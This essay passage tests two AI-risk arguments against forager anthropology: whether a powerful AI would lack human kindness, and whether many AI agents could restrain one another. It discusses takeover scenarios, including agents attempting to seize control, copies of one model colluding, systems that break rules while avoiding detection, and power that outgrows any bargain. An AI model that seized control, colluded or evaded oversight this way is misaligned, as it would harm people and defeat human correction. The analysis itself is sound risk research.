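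In another way the comparison overstates it, because some peoples who could have kept slaves on a large scale, such as the Yurok and Hupa, did not. Their customs seem to have mattered as well as their power. Yudkowsky and Soares give much of the credit for the end of most slavery to the Christian belief that one God made everybody, and they are not sure people would have reached the same view another way. An optimist could reply that many opponents of slavery had nothing to fear from slaves and opposed it anyway. Both are right about the history, so strong people can restrain themselves, but nobody should rely on them to do so.

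### Seasons, poor proxies and killing

If politics changed with the seasons, a man who held power for one season knew he would soon be living as an ordinary neighbour of the people he had whipped. People who expect to lose power have a reason to use it carefully. Seasonal politics therefore barely weakens the argument about kindness, because the threat of punishment was only delayed. An AI that could keep power indefinitely would not face that threat.

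The Plains police are an encouraging example for the argument about coalitions. People gave them the power to beat and even kill, and then took it back. But the end of the hunt made taking it back much easier, because the camps separated and the police had nobody left to control. People may depend on AI agents all year, so they would need a deliberate substitute for the end of the hunt, such as permissions that expire unless someone renews them.

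If recent foragers are a poor guide to Pleistocene ones, we know less about the conditions under which kindness evolved. This weakens any claim about its origins, including the claim that selection worked mostly among near equals. It has much less effect on the claim that early humans were roughly equal in strength, because people with only spears and clubs could still attack a sleeping bully together. It does not affect the version of the argument that is about present incentives.

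The argument about coalitions doesn't depend much on whether recent foragers are good proxies for ancient ones either. The !Kung did combine against /Twi, whatever people did in the Ice Age. Schrire's question about whether foragers resemble one another because they all had more powerful neighbours is more relevant. If foragers became egalitarian partly because stronger outsiders surrounded them, their coalitions are evidence of how groups behave when someone else is in charge. That may be a fair comparison for AI agents working under human laws, but a poor one for agents that nobody outside the group can control.

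Frequent killing would make both arguments more worrying. If war caused close to the 14 per cent of adult deaths that Bowles estimates, selection may have favoured people who were loyal to their own group and dangerous to others. Inherited kindness would then extend mainly to one's own group, and an AI that somehow acquired it might not count people as members of its group. Hendrycks makes the same point with chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack outsiders. If killing was as rare as Lee's !Kung figures suggest, fear of being killed had less influence on inherited motives, although cruel people could still have suffered by losing friends and partners.

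A balance of power also protects bystanders poorly if it often breaks down into fighting, and Hobbes thought that equality led to war. If two alliances of AI agents fought over power stations and computers, people could suffer badly even if neither side won.

### One success or a reliable one

A single egalitarian camp is enough to show that near equals can sometimes restrain their strongest member. But anyone who wants to protect the world this way needs to know how often it works. Boehm's survey doesn't give a rate, and nobody has counted the camps in which a bully won.

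Forager communities could also survive a coalition's failure. /Twi had killed at least two people before his neighbours stopped him, and the community carried on. If a bully got his way, families could often move to another camp. People would have nowhere comparable to go if an AI took control of the world.

Suppose AI agents make 100 independent attempts to seize control, and a coalition of the other agents has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the coalition would have to stop about 99.95 per cent of attempts. A complete record of every !Kung camp could not establish a success rate that high.

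Hendrycks's condition that no agent be stronger than the rest combined may be too weak as well. He notes that power tends to concentrate, and gives the example of eight billionaires who own as much as the poorer half of humanity. Suppose that among 100 agents, the second most powerful has half the power of the first, the third has a third of it, and so on. The most powerful agent has 19 per cent of the total, which easily meets his condition, but the top eight together have more power than the other 92. Copies of one model might also collude easily or all share the same flaw, so a thousand copies could provide little more protection than one.

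### The premises that owe nothing to anthropology

Both arguments depend heavily on how much more capable than people an AI would be. If the gap is small, people can still use both of Hobbes's methods, secrecy and alliance. An AI that runs on electricity and equipment under human control is vulnerable even if it is cleverer than any of the people running them. If the gap is very large, both methods may fail, because it is hard to conspire against something that can read every message and never sleeps. Differences in strength between foragers were never nearly that large, so evidence about Pleistocene chiefs can't help estimate the gap.

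Another premise is that training would not produce kindness, although natural selection did. Developers train most current AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its outputs get closer to what they reward. Evolution could favour kindness only through its effects on survival and reproduction, whereas developers can reward considerate answers directly. They also have more control over a model in training than any forager had over a neighbour. So even if kindness first evolved under the threat of punishment by near equals, training might produce it in another way.

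Pessimists reply, with good reason, that training rewards what a model does, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. A system could be reliable and polite because it cares about people, or because that behaviour earned rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without any blood in it. Hendrycks adds that selection continues after training, because companies keep and copy the systems that serve them best. A system whose only rule is to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. If such systems bring in more money, competition could undo what the developers intended. Archaeology can't settle these disagreements, because they are about machine learning and markets.

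AI also learns from human writing. A model trained to predict what people write has to learn a great deal about kindness, including how kind people talk and what they would refuse to do. The writing is the same whether the writers' ancestors became kind among equals, under chiefs, or in bands that killed their neighbours, so the argument about origins is much less relevant to any AI that gets its values mainly from text.

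A model can learn about kindness without becoming kind, however. Human writing also contains a great deal of cruelty, which a model can presumably imitate too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system trained to predict human text and solve artificial problems would develop goals in its own odd way. They think kindness is much more likely to appear among intelligent aliens than in such a system. That seems too confident, given that the training material is full of human motives, but nobody yet knows how far the system would adopt those motives as its own.

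### What optimists reply

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith challenges the idea that the strong respect the weak only when they must. (Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.) He writes that in Yudkowsky's picture, only power or ethics can stop one party from overrunning another, and AI would have all the power and no ethics. Carlsmith answers that humans often do have ethics that restrain them. He recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens whose society he disliked. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter them to escape.

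The example is a reason to think that kindness, once it exists, can outlast the need for it. But it is only a thought experiment, and some foragers who had real power kept slaves. Carlsmith is describing human values and does not promise that AI will share them. He reports Yudkowsky's answer that such niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures.

Optimists can also say that a little kindness might be enough. People spend money protecting wild animals that could never reward them, and spending so little is hardly an evolutionary disadvantage. An AI with enormous resources could keep everyone comfortable with a tiny fraction of them. But a slight concern for others does little good when a stronger desire conflicts with it. People also eat animals, and they spend far more on that than on protecting them.

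*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as broadly capable as a person but with goals that conflict with ours, would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. It bases this on history, in which species and human groups with conflicting goals have often reached arrangements that were not catastrophic for either side.

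The San of western Kweneng, who kept much of their independence beside more powerful neighbours, fit this picture fairly well. But examples of coexistence come disproportionately from groups that survived. Farmers replaced or absorbed the foragers around the Mediterranean thousands of years before anthropologists could describe them, so looking only at foragers whom anthropologists have met makes coexistence with farmers seem safer than it was.

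Another reply is that AI would gain more from peace than from conflict. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war destroys lives and resources, so rational rivals should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. By this reasoning, even an AI that cared nothing for people might obey the law and trade with them. But Fearon also explained why such bargains fail, and one of his reasons applies directly to AI. A side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it could demand better ones. A salmon chief has much the same problem when a family's alternatives get worse. The promise of peaceful trade is therefore most convincing if AI stops gaining power over people, or if people can build institutions that would still bind it after it had gained more.

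The table gives the effect of each finding about foragers, if it is true, on the two arguments.

| Finding | Powerful AI may lack human kindness | Many AI agents could restrain one another |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy was common | Slightly weaker, because kindness did not need political equality | Much weaker, because near equals often failed to restrain the strong |
| Politics was seasonal | Little changed, because leaders still expected to lose power | Mixed, because people took power back but the end of the hunt helped them |
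| Recent foragers are poor proxies | Weaker about origins, unchanged about present incentives | Little changed, because recent coalitions are still real examples |
| Killing was frequent | More worrying, because inherited kindness may stop at the edge of the group | Weaker, because restraint by force can fail or harm bystanders |
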